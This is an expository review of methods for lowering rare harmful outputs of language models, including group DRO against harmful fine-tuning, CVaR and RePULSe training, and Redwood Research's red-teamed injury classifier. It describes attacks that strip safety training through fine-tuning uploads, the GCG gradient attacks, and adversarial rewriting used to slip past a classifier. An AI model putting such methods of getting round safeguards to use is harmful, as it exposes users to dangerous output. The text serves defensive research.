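Labeling groups by hand is often impractical. Delzer and Bender also ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that sorts examples by which parts of the image influenced the model. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the small groups were very rare.

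The most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped develop, so an independent test would be valuable. The method edits each training image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher, such as a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. Because it creates new examples, it can work even when a group is empty, in which case group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot run. But it needs an image generator that can produce the missing kind of example and a teacher who can label it correctly.

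## Group DRO applied to a language model's safety data

The benchmark experiments mostly used classifiers and groups that people had labeled in advance. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), Chen, Han and colleagues applied group DRO to language models that write answers, and they had to find the groups themselves.

Chen and colleagues changed a model's safety training so that later fine-tuning would weaken it less. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Some companies sell it as a service, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them and runs the result. Beforehand, the provider trains the model on safety examples, each of which pairs a potentially malicious request with a safe reply. A few harmful examples in a customer's upload can undo much of this safety training, and even a harmless upload can weaken it.

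### Finding the examples that break

To form the groups, Chen and colleagues took a model that had already been through safety training and staged an attack on it. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, after mixing in 10% harmful data. As this training went on, they repeatedly gave the model the requests from its own safety examples and checked whether its answers had become harmful. For each safety example $i$ they counted

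$$F_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[h_i^{t}>h_i^{0}\big]$$

Here $h_i^t$ is 1 if the model's answer to request $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 if it is safe, and $h_i^0$ is the same score before the staged attack. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An example is "vulnerable" if $F_i$ is at least 1, which means the model answered safely at first and harmfully at some later check. All other examples are "invulnerable". Oddly, this includes requests the model answered harmfully from the start, because their count is zero.

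A provider can't know what its customers will upload, so a staged attack is useful only if different uploads make the model forget the same safety examples. Chen and colleagues compared uploads with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data. The model forgot roughly twice as many safety examples when the upload contained harmful data, but it forgot many of the same examples in all three cases. They also found substantial overlap in the forgotten examples across three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic and solving grade-school math problems.

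The vulnerable examples are a minority of the safety data, so ERM gives them little weight. The model's loss on them also rises more steeply when its parameters change, which helps explain why fine-tuning undoes the model's safe responses to them first.

### Training on the weaker group

Chen and colleagues then repeated the safety training with a different objective for each group:

$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i=\alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\rVert}$$

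Here $i$ stands for a group, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the model's loss on that group. The displacement $\epsilon_i$ moves the parameters a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest, whereas latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations. This displacement stands in for the shift that a customer's fine-tuning will cause later. The mixing factor $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe replies and then learns to keep them when its parameters move.

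The displacement may also give group DRO a higher loss to act on. On CelebA, group DRO made no difference once the classifiers fitted every group's training examples. The vulnerable safety examples pose a similar problem, because the model learns them and forgets them only later. Their loss can be close to zero at the current parameters but much higher a short distance away, and the displaced loss captures that increase.

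A sampler chooses which group to train on. It starts with equal probabilities $q_i$, draws a group, computes $f_i$ on examples from it, and updates that group's probability:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i\,\exp\!\Big(\eta_q\,\frac{f_i(\theta)}{q_i}\Big)$$

It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Dividing by $q_i$ compensates for updating only the group that the sampler drew. A group drawn a fifth of the time gets an update five times as large when it is drawn, so its average update per step depends only on its loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues drew all groups equally often and took larger steps on the worse ones, whereas the sampler here draws the worse group more often.

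The new safety training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training. Of two rival defenses, Vaccine takes about twice as much and Booster about three times as much.

### Results against other defenses

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 2,000 safety examples. After safety training, Chen and colleagues simulated the customer's fine-tuning by training the model on 1,000 examples of a task (700 for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions), 10% of which were harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 new malicious requests that a moderation model classified as harmful.

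They compared their method with ordinary safety training and three other defenses. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful text toward random noise, and Booster limits how much a simulated harmful update lowers the loss on harmful data. Each table cell gives the harmful score (lower is better), then accuracy on the customer's task, both in percent.

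| Safety training | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Math (GSM8K) | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 / 91.0 | 33.1 / 87.4 | 41.6 / 6.8 | 30.5 / 39.7 | 34.5 / 56.2 |
| RepNoise | 27.9 / 90.4 | 27.3 / 84.0 | 41.8 / 6.6 | 34.7 / 36.2 | 32.9 / 54.3 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 / 89.4 | 30.3 / 85.6 | 34.7 / 6.2 | 32.5 / 38.6 | 31.3 / 55.0 |
| Booster | 25.9 / 91.8 | 31.9 / 87.0 | 41.0 / 6.4 | 40.2 / 39.4 | 34.8 / 56.2 |
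| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | 20.0 / 91.0 | 21.1 / 87.4 | 31.1 / 8.6 | 27.1 / 40.1 | 24.8 / 56.8 |

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment had the lowest harmful score on every task, averaging almost 10 points below ordinary safety training, with no loss of accuracy. Its lead on AlpacaEval was only 3.4 points. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, so that lead could be luck. Math accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the models stayed useful, since every version solved less than 9% of the problems.

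Chen and colleagues varied the attack on the film-review task. When the uploaded data was entirely harmless, the harmful score was 12.4% with their method and 23.1% with ordinary safety training. When 20% of the data was harmful, the scores were 25.3% and 38.8%, so their method did slightly worse on this data than ordinary safety training did on harmless data. Longer fine-tuning also weakened the defense. The harmful score with their method rose from 14.6% after one pass through the customer's data to 20.0% after five, though ordinary safety training was at 27.7% after a single pass.

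The method was also tested on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different developer, using the groups found with Llama. After five passes, the harmful score was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% for ordinary safety training and 29.5% for the best competing method. This suggests that the same safety examples are fragile in both models. The evidence would be stronger with a Qwen run that left out the groups, because the displaced loss might account for much of the gain.

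### How much the groups contributed

On the film-review task, Chen and colleagues changed or removed the grouping and measured the harmful score again.

| Version | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 91.0 |
| 10% of examples swapped between the groups | 21.1 | 91.2 |
| No groups | 26.4 | 90.1 |
| Fixed sampling that corrects for group size | 28.6 | 90.4 |
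| Vulnerable examples only | 29.3 | 90.2 |
| Invulnerable examples only | 34.0 | 91.2 |

Ordinary safety training scored 32.9% on this task. If the version without groups kept the displaced loss, as its description implies, the displaced loss accounts for about 6.5 points of the improvement and the groups for another 6.4, or about half. But nobody tested the groups without the displaced loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain group DRO would have helped.

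Fixed sampling, which balances the groups, did worse here than ignoring the groups, and the adaptive sampler beat it by 8.6 points. This is surprising because balancing worked about as well as group DRO on most of the image benchmarks. Full balancing may be too drastic here, as it may have been on MultiNLI. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the tables give one figure per setting with no spread across training runs.

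Chen and colleagues scored all the test requests together and did not report results for the vulnerable kind separately. Their results therefore show that a worst-group objective lowered the average rate of harmful answers, but not whether it narrowed the gap between the groups, which was its stated purpose.

### A stable group, and what lies outside it

This was a favorable case for transfer. The provider can find the fragile examples before any customer arrives, and they stay much the same when the task, the share of harmful data or even the model changes. Moving a tenth of the examples to the wrong group had little effect, just as group DRO on CelebA worked with rough group definitions. Each example also comes with a safe reply, so the training loss is easy to compute.

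All of this depends on the safety data containing the dangerous request. The staged attack can only measure failures on requests the provider has already collected, and the sampler can only draw from those requests. A type of harm missing from the 2,000 examples belongs to neither group.

The experiments did not test this limit. The new requests and the harmful uploads both came from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, and the safety examples came from an enriched version of it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, reports the same weakness in how researchers test defenses of this type: they mainly use harmful data from the training distribution, and nobody has systematically evaluated the defenses on other distributions.

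Even the best-defended Llama model gave harmful answers to a fifth of the malicious requests in the film-review test, so the experiment provides no evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

Another weakness, according to *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), is that a defense applied only during safety training may not hold up if the customer fine-tunes for many steps or at a high learning rate, because the defense is fixed before the customer starts. Chen and colleagues tested up to five passes over the customer's data, at a learning rate less than a third of the one they used for safety training.

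Antibody adds a second defense during the customer's fine-tuning by lowering the weight of examples that look harmful. Applying a worst-case objective such as CVaR to the customer's data could do the opposite. A model that has learned to refuse has a high loss on harmful answers, so CVaR would give those answers more weight and teach the model to produce them. High loss is a useful guide to what a model should learn only if the developer wants the target answers.

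### Groups that change as the model learns

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment fixes its groups before training, whereas Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) let groups change during training in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They grouped math problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model had recently solved each problem in at least one of eight attempts. A problem moves to an easier group as the model gets better at it, and training gives more weight to groups with high average losses.

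In a small study on MATH, a collection of math problems, ordinary reinforcement learning solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems on the first attempt. Group DRO with class-based groups raised this to 37.7%, and a version that smoothed each group's loss over time reached 39.6%. The smoothing kept the weight spread over about 24 groups, while the class-based version narrowed to about 12. In the main experiments, which used the changing difficulty groups, the share of benchmark problems solved within eight attempts rose by 5 to 7 points for models of three sizes.

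So group DRO can work on generated text without labeled groups, at least when a program can check the answers. But when harmful outputs are rare, the method has little signal to learn from. It samples four answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the four. If all four get the same score, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, all four answers will be harmless 99.6% of the time. Raising the group weight doesn't help, because it only multiplies a signal that is already close to zero.

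Standard group DRO can also make a model worse. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, with nine categories of communication as the groups. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models, by 1.9 points on average for the main labels. Their modified version improved all four. Like Panaganti and colleagues, they smoothed the group losses, because a small batch may contain few examples of a group and give a noisy estimate of its loss. They also raised the weight of persistently hard groups without lowering the weight of easy ones.

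### Dialects, types of harm and users

Some groups in safety data are easy to name. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that screen requests to image generators and found that several treat the same request differently depending on its dialect. They then trained their own filter using 12 groups: standard American English and five other varieties of English, each divided into harmful and harmless requests.

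When 99.5% of the training data was in standard English, worst-group accuracy averaged 84.6% with ERM, 90.8% with ERM on group-balanced batches, and 91.5% with group DRO. Kim and colleagues credit the balanced batches for most of the gain. Even that is uncertain, because the standard deviation across each method's ten training runs was 17 to 20 points.

The amount of dialect data affected worst-group accuracy far more than the objective did. The training set held roughly 4,150 requests, so 0.5% of it is about 21, or two for each of the ten dialect groups. At 1%, or about four per group, ERM reached 99.5% worst-group accuracy. With no dialect examples, ERM's accuracy fell to 68.2%, and group DRO could not run. The task was easy, however, since ERM was almost perfect on balanced data.

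Safety data can also be grouped by type of harm, and safety training protects against some types better than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs before half of the attacks on a model succeed. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small model with extra safety training, this amount varied about fivefold between categories, and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attackers even got more harmful output per unit of computation than from the same model without the extra training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the safety data covers some types of harm much more thoroughly than others.

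This looks like the kind of imbalance group DRO was designed to correct, although the researchers did not try to correct it. But a model might have an equally low training loss on every category and still be much easier to attack in one of them, so the groups' losses would have to include some form of attack, as the displaced loss does in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment. The fivefold spread also comes from a single family of attacks, based on prompt templates. Against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients, the extra safety training raised the overall attack success rate from 36% to 67%. Groups based only on harm category would not capture differences between attacks, so the developer would also have to divide the data by type of attack.

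Groups can also consist of users. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a form of group DRO to match the opinions of the worst-served country more closely, and it improved the loss and accuracy for that group. They note that the method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. Their goal was to serve people with different preferences more equally, so the experiment is evidence about the algorithm but not about suppressing dangerous outputs.

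## Fine-tuning losses that weight the worst outputs

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases, requires only a score for each output, not the list of groups that group DRO needs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, produces such scores, and researchers have adapted it to optimize CVaR.

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the average return:

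$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[G_\theta(x,y)\big],\qquad G_\theta(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a response, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that response. The return $G$ is the reward $r$ minus a penalty for drifting from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model may exploit quirks of the reward model and write repetitive or unnatural text. The risk-averse version replaces the average return with the CVaR of the return, which here means the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of returns.

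A model trained with RLHF is less likely than the image classifiers to run out of training errors, because it writes new responses at every step and some are still poor.

### The worst prompts or the worst responses

The lowest returns can come from all responses pooled together, or from the responses to each prompt separately:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G_\theta(X,Y)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G_\theta(X,Y)\mid X\big)\Big]$$

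Suppose a developer has 100 prompts. Ten are hostile, and every response to them has a return of −5. For each of the other 90, 90% of responses have a return of 1 and 10% have a return of −3. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the pooled tail contains only responses to the hostile prompts, so its average return is −5. Training would put no weight on the lapses on ordinary prompts until returns on the hostile prompts improved. The per-prompt version averages the worst 10% of responses to each prompt, which gives 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.2, with 90% of the weight on ordinary prompts.

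Pooling therefore suits a model that fails consistently on a few prompts, while the per-prompt version suits one that fails occasionally on many.

### Narrowing each batch to its lowest returns

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses the pooled tail. At each step, the method samples a batch of prompts, usually 128, generates one response to each, and updates the model using only the responses with the lowest returns. Since each response has a different prompt, the method concentrates on prompts that are hard to answer well.

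A model trained only on its worst responses from the start would have few good ones to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive examples and use the whole batch for the first $i_0$ steps. After that, the number of responses used at step $i$ is

$$B_i=\left\lceil B\cdot\max\left(\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{i-i_0}{i_1-i_0}\right)\right\rceil$$

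$B$ is the full batch size, $i_1$ is the step at which the narrowing ends, and the brackets mean rounding up. In one task with $\alpha$ set to 40%, the method used all 128 responses up to step 30, then narrowed to the lowest 90 by step 108 and the lowest 52 by step 185. Training stopped at step 194, so the method optimized the intended 40% tail for only the last ten steps.

The models continued texts whose openings were often negative or toxic. The reward was higher for positive continuations in the film-review task and for nontoxic continuations in two other tasks, which used Wikipedia comments and web text. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards and also scored the finished models.

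Chaudhary and colleagues reported results for all prompts and for hard prompts, whose opening text the classifier scored worst. The table shows two single-run comparisons between ordinary RLHF and the risk-averse version. Higher scores are better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed piece of good text, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Hard prompts: ordinary | Hard prompts: risk-averse | All prompts: ordinary | All prompts: risk-averse | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: risk-averse |
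|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Web text, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | 2.44 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 147.3 | 155.2 |

Across three training runs with GPT-2, the hard-prompt score on Wikipedia comments rose from 1.69 to 2.06, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.06. On film reviews it rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51, so this gain is much less certain.

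These results support the view that the objective transfers, at least for a tail of 20% to 40%. The average reward also rose, which is surprising because the method discards the best responses. One possible reason is that ordinary RLHF may still have been improving when training ended, after fewer than 300 steps. The risk-averse models may also have moved further from their starting point, as their higher perplexity suggests. When Chaudhary and colleagues narrowed $\alpha$ from 40% to 20% on film reviews, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6.

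The hard-prompt score is also an average over responses to difficult prompts, so it could improve even if the worst of every thousand responses to each prompt stayed just as bad.

### A risk level that the user can set

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) targeted the per-prompt tail in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained a single model to work at many values of $\alpha$, so that a user could choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it. During training, the method picks a random $\alpha$ for each prompt and optimizes the CVaR of the returns at that level.

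To compute CVaR, they use a formula with an adjustable threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

If returns of 1 to 10 are equally likely and $\alpha$ is 20%, a threshold of 2 reaches the maximum. Only the return of 1 is below it, so the expected shortfall is 0.1 and the formula gives 2 − 0.1/0.2 = 1.5, the average of the two lowest returns. In training, a small neural network predicts the threshold from the prompt and $\alpha$. All responses with returns above the threshold count equally, so training does not reward improving a response that is already above it.

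Liu and colleagues make the language model's parameters depend on $\alpha$. They add five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and a small network mixes the five sets according to $\alpha$. For a 70-million-parameter model, this adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. They also trained a model with the risk level written into the prompt, but that gave weaker control.

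Training lasted 10,000 updates, each using 8 prompts with 32 responses per prompt. The training levels were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Liu and colleagues tested at the levels in between and sampled 64 responses per prompt, so the worst 20% meant the worst 13 responses. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, the main model, on a task that covers 19 categories of harm. The score is the negative of the harmfulness cost assigned by a separate model, so higher is safer. The rows with a fixed $\alpha$ use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

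| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| No fine-tuning, risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Fixed α of 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Fixed α of 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level tested | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

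The adjustable model nearly matched the separate models. Liu and colleagues also had Gemma 4, a language model not used in the training, judge the safety of the responses. It chose the separate models' responses in 52% to 56% of comparisons on this task. Tests with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results.

The two fixed models are better evidence about the objective because they differ only in $\alpha$. On the worst 20% of responses, the model trained with $\alpha$ at 10% scored almost 3 points higher than the one trained at 90%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 across five runs. The 10% model also scored higher on the worst 80%, so the results on this task give no reason to choose a higher $\alpha$. However, the score measures only harmfulness, so it would miss problems such as over-refusal.

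The comparison also mixes the two kinds of tail. Liu and colleagues write the earlier method's objective as a per-prompt CVaR, although that method ranks responses across a whole batch. Their training algorithm usually did slightly better when both methods used a fixed $\alpha$. They attribute this gain to the threshold formula, but part of it might come from training on the same per-prompt tail that the test measures.

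Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing $\alpha$ in any field that uses CVaR, though they note that studies of energy systems often try values from 10% down to 1%. They also warn that someone could raise $\alpha$ to make a model less careful, and they recommend that in high-stakes uses the operator restrict users to a tested range and log the values users choose.

Their theory covers untrained risk levels only between the lowest and highest levels used in training. Much lower levels would also make the updates noisier. Their bound on the squared error in the threshold network's gradient grows in proportion to $1/\alpha_{\min}^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the lowest level. For a fixed number of samples, lowering that level from 10% to one in a million would multiply the bound by ten billion.

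### When the failure is not in the batch

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 responses for each update and sets $\alpha$ to 1%, so that the CVaR loss uses only the worst 100. If a dangerous output has a probability of one in a million, about 99% of batches contain none, and the update then comes entirely from ordinary poor responses, such as rude or muddled ones. In the other 1%, the dangerous output would usually be among the worst 100. CVaR then gives it a weight of 1/100 instead of the 1/10,000 it would have in an ordinary average, but doesn't make it appear in more batches.

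Lowering $\alpha$ does not solve this. At 0.01%, the loss would use only the worst of the 10,000 responses in each batch, and 99% of the time that would still be an ordinary poor response rather than the failure. A larger batch would help, but it would have to hold millions of responses to catch the failure reliably.

Chaudhary and colleagues generated about 25,000 responses in total in their film-review training with GPT-2. A one-in-a-million output would have had about a 2.5% chance of appearing at all. Liu and colleagues generated about 2.6 million responses in each training run, so such an output would be expected to appear two or three times per run if its probability stayed constant.

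Training on a fixed dataset has a stricter limit, because no amount of further sampling can add a missing failure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method of this kind. It skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced its average loss with the worst case over distributions near the training data. One version penalizes losses that change quickly when the data changes. Another gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to

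$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that pair, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times its weight.

Xu and colleagues wanted models to cope with users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. With the weighted loss, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 62% to 75% on a test of following instructions and from 3% to 22% on math problems, but fell from 44% to 36% on multistep reasoning. These tests don't measure rare harmful outputs.

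### A second model that proposes bad outputs

Ordinary RLHF has a similar difficulty, according to Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so direct corrections become less frequent as the output becomes rarer. The output's probability can still fall indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the model generalizes from similar outputs it did produce.

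That second effect may be useful. In preliminary tests of a simpler method, Zhao and colleagues found that penalizing a broad set of low-scoring outputs reduced the very worst ones more than penalizing only those did. Training on ordinary poor responses can therefore reduce rarer failures if the two are similar enough.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model adds another limit. For the return defined above, the best possible model is

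$$p^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Any output that was possible before training is still possible afterward. If $\beta$ is 2 and one response scores 10 points lower than another, training cuts its odds relative to the other by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. To reduce the odds further than this optimum does, a developer has to accept a lower average return.

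RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, samples bad outputs deliberately and pushes their probability down. It first defines a target distribution for each prompt:

$$\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\,r(x,y)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how much extra weight the target distribution gives to low-reward responses. Suppose a dangerous response has a probability of one in a million and a reward 4 points below that of every other response. With $\kappa$ at 5, its weight relative to the others rises by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the dangerous response makes up 99.8% of the target distribution.

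Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline $b$ and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The second term lowers the probability of responses drawn from the target distribution. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

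Zhao and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning in the second term as well, with the average reward of the bad samples as the baseline. This raised the probability of the least bad samples, and the model soon learned to produce responses that were poor but not quite the worst. They avoided this by lowering the probability of all the bad samples.

Nobody can sample exactly from the target distribution, so a second language model, the proposal model, learns to imitate it. The method draws several responses from the proposal model, whose probability for a response is $q(y\mid x)$, and weights each response by

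$$\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\,r(x,y)}}{q(y\mid x)}$$

It then rescales the weights to sum to one. This corrects for the difference between the proposal model's typical responses and those in the target. The two models train at the same time, so the proposal model can search for new bad outputs as the old ones become rare. Its training objective favors covering many kinds of bad output over producing one kind reliably.

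The first experiment was small enough that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the single prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). A toxicity classifier gave the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made bad outputs less likely but then made little further progress. With RePULSe, their probability kept falling and ended much lower, at nearly the same average reward.

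The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose after reading examples.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | About −7 to 7 | About −10 to 10 |
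| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average return and the probability of bad outputs for both models, though for the smaller model only in the settings where bad outputs were rarest. Zhao and colleagues also compared the average return within the worst 0.01% of outputs for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one, and reached similar conclusions. They chose those fractions to match the reward thresholds, so the failures in these tests occurred at very roughly one in 10,000 and three in 1,000. These rates are much more relevant than a 10% tail, but they are still at least a hundred times higher than one in a million.

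RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based attack, though this test used only ten prompts per model. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses to the altered prompt fell below the threshold, which is stricter than trying each prompt once.

RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step because it samples from two models. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the other methods. It still performed better, but the other methods had almost stopped improving by then. In tests with a weaker penalty for drifting, where training takes longer to settle, RePULSe with two passes through the data did much worse than ordinary methods with four. The extra computation is therefore easiest to justify near the end of training.

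It is less clear whether the proposal model could find a one-in-a-million failure. It learns from its own samples and may start as a copy of the main model, so at first it would rarely produce the failure either. Training can move it toward the failure through progressively worse responses, if the reward falls along the way. There would be no such path to a dangerous output that resembles good responses more than bad ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model with very few bad outputs at the start may give the proposal model little to learn from. They also note that a capable proposal model would be dangerous if someone stole or released it, since its purpose is to write harmful text.

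### Failures that the reward model scores well

CVaR training and RePULSe both identify the worst outputs by their rewards. If the reward model gives a dangerous response a high score, the response is not in the tail, however small $\alpha$ is. RePULSe would search away from that response. With $\kappa$ at 5, scoring one point higher than the others would cut its relative weight in the target by a factor of about 150. The reinforcement-learning term would also make the response more likely.

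Harmless outputs with low scores cause the opposite problem. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a very low score to one harmless response in a thousand. A batch of 10,000 would contain about ten of these and usually no dangerous outputs. As real failures become rarer, the reward model's mistakes make up a larger share of the lowest-scoring outputs.

The experiments give some evidence of both problems. In the DistilGPT2 test, the trained model scored well with continuations such as "contributor contributor", which are inoffensive but meaningless. The proposal model trained with SmolLM wrote harmful answers to harmful requests, but its answers to ordinary questions tended toward nonsense, so part of the training suppressed nonsense. Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds low to avoid counting such text as bad, and accepted that they would miss some undesirable outputs.

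A test that uses the training reward can't reveal what that reward misses. Chaudhary and colleagues scored their models with the same classifiers that had trained them, and the bad-output rates for RePULSe were calculated with the same reward models used in its training. The Gemma 4 comparison by Liu and colleagues is more independent, although another language model may miss some of the same problems. They suggest that people could score a set of responses to each prompt and average the lowest scores. This would catch dangerous responses that the reward model scores highly, if they are common enough to appear in the set.

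## Redwood Research's injury classifier and the use of red-team examples

When a failure is too rare to turn up in random samples, a developer can pay people to look for it or train a model to do so. The failures they find, and the prompts that cause them, are called red-team data. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, tried to use such data to make one kind of failure almost impossible. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that had to continue stories without any character getting injured. Injuries were a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. People can recognize an injury in a story, but nobody can write a program that does so reliably.

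### Three rounds of attack

A language model generated a sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and sampled another. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. A catastrophic failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier failed to reject.

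Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on snippets from their story collection, each with three sentences and a continuation. They then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and the classifier's estimated probability of injury was below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

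People labeled all of the resulting examples, and many turned out to be harmless.

| Source of training examples | Number | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

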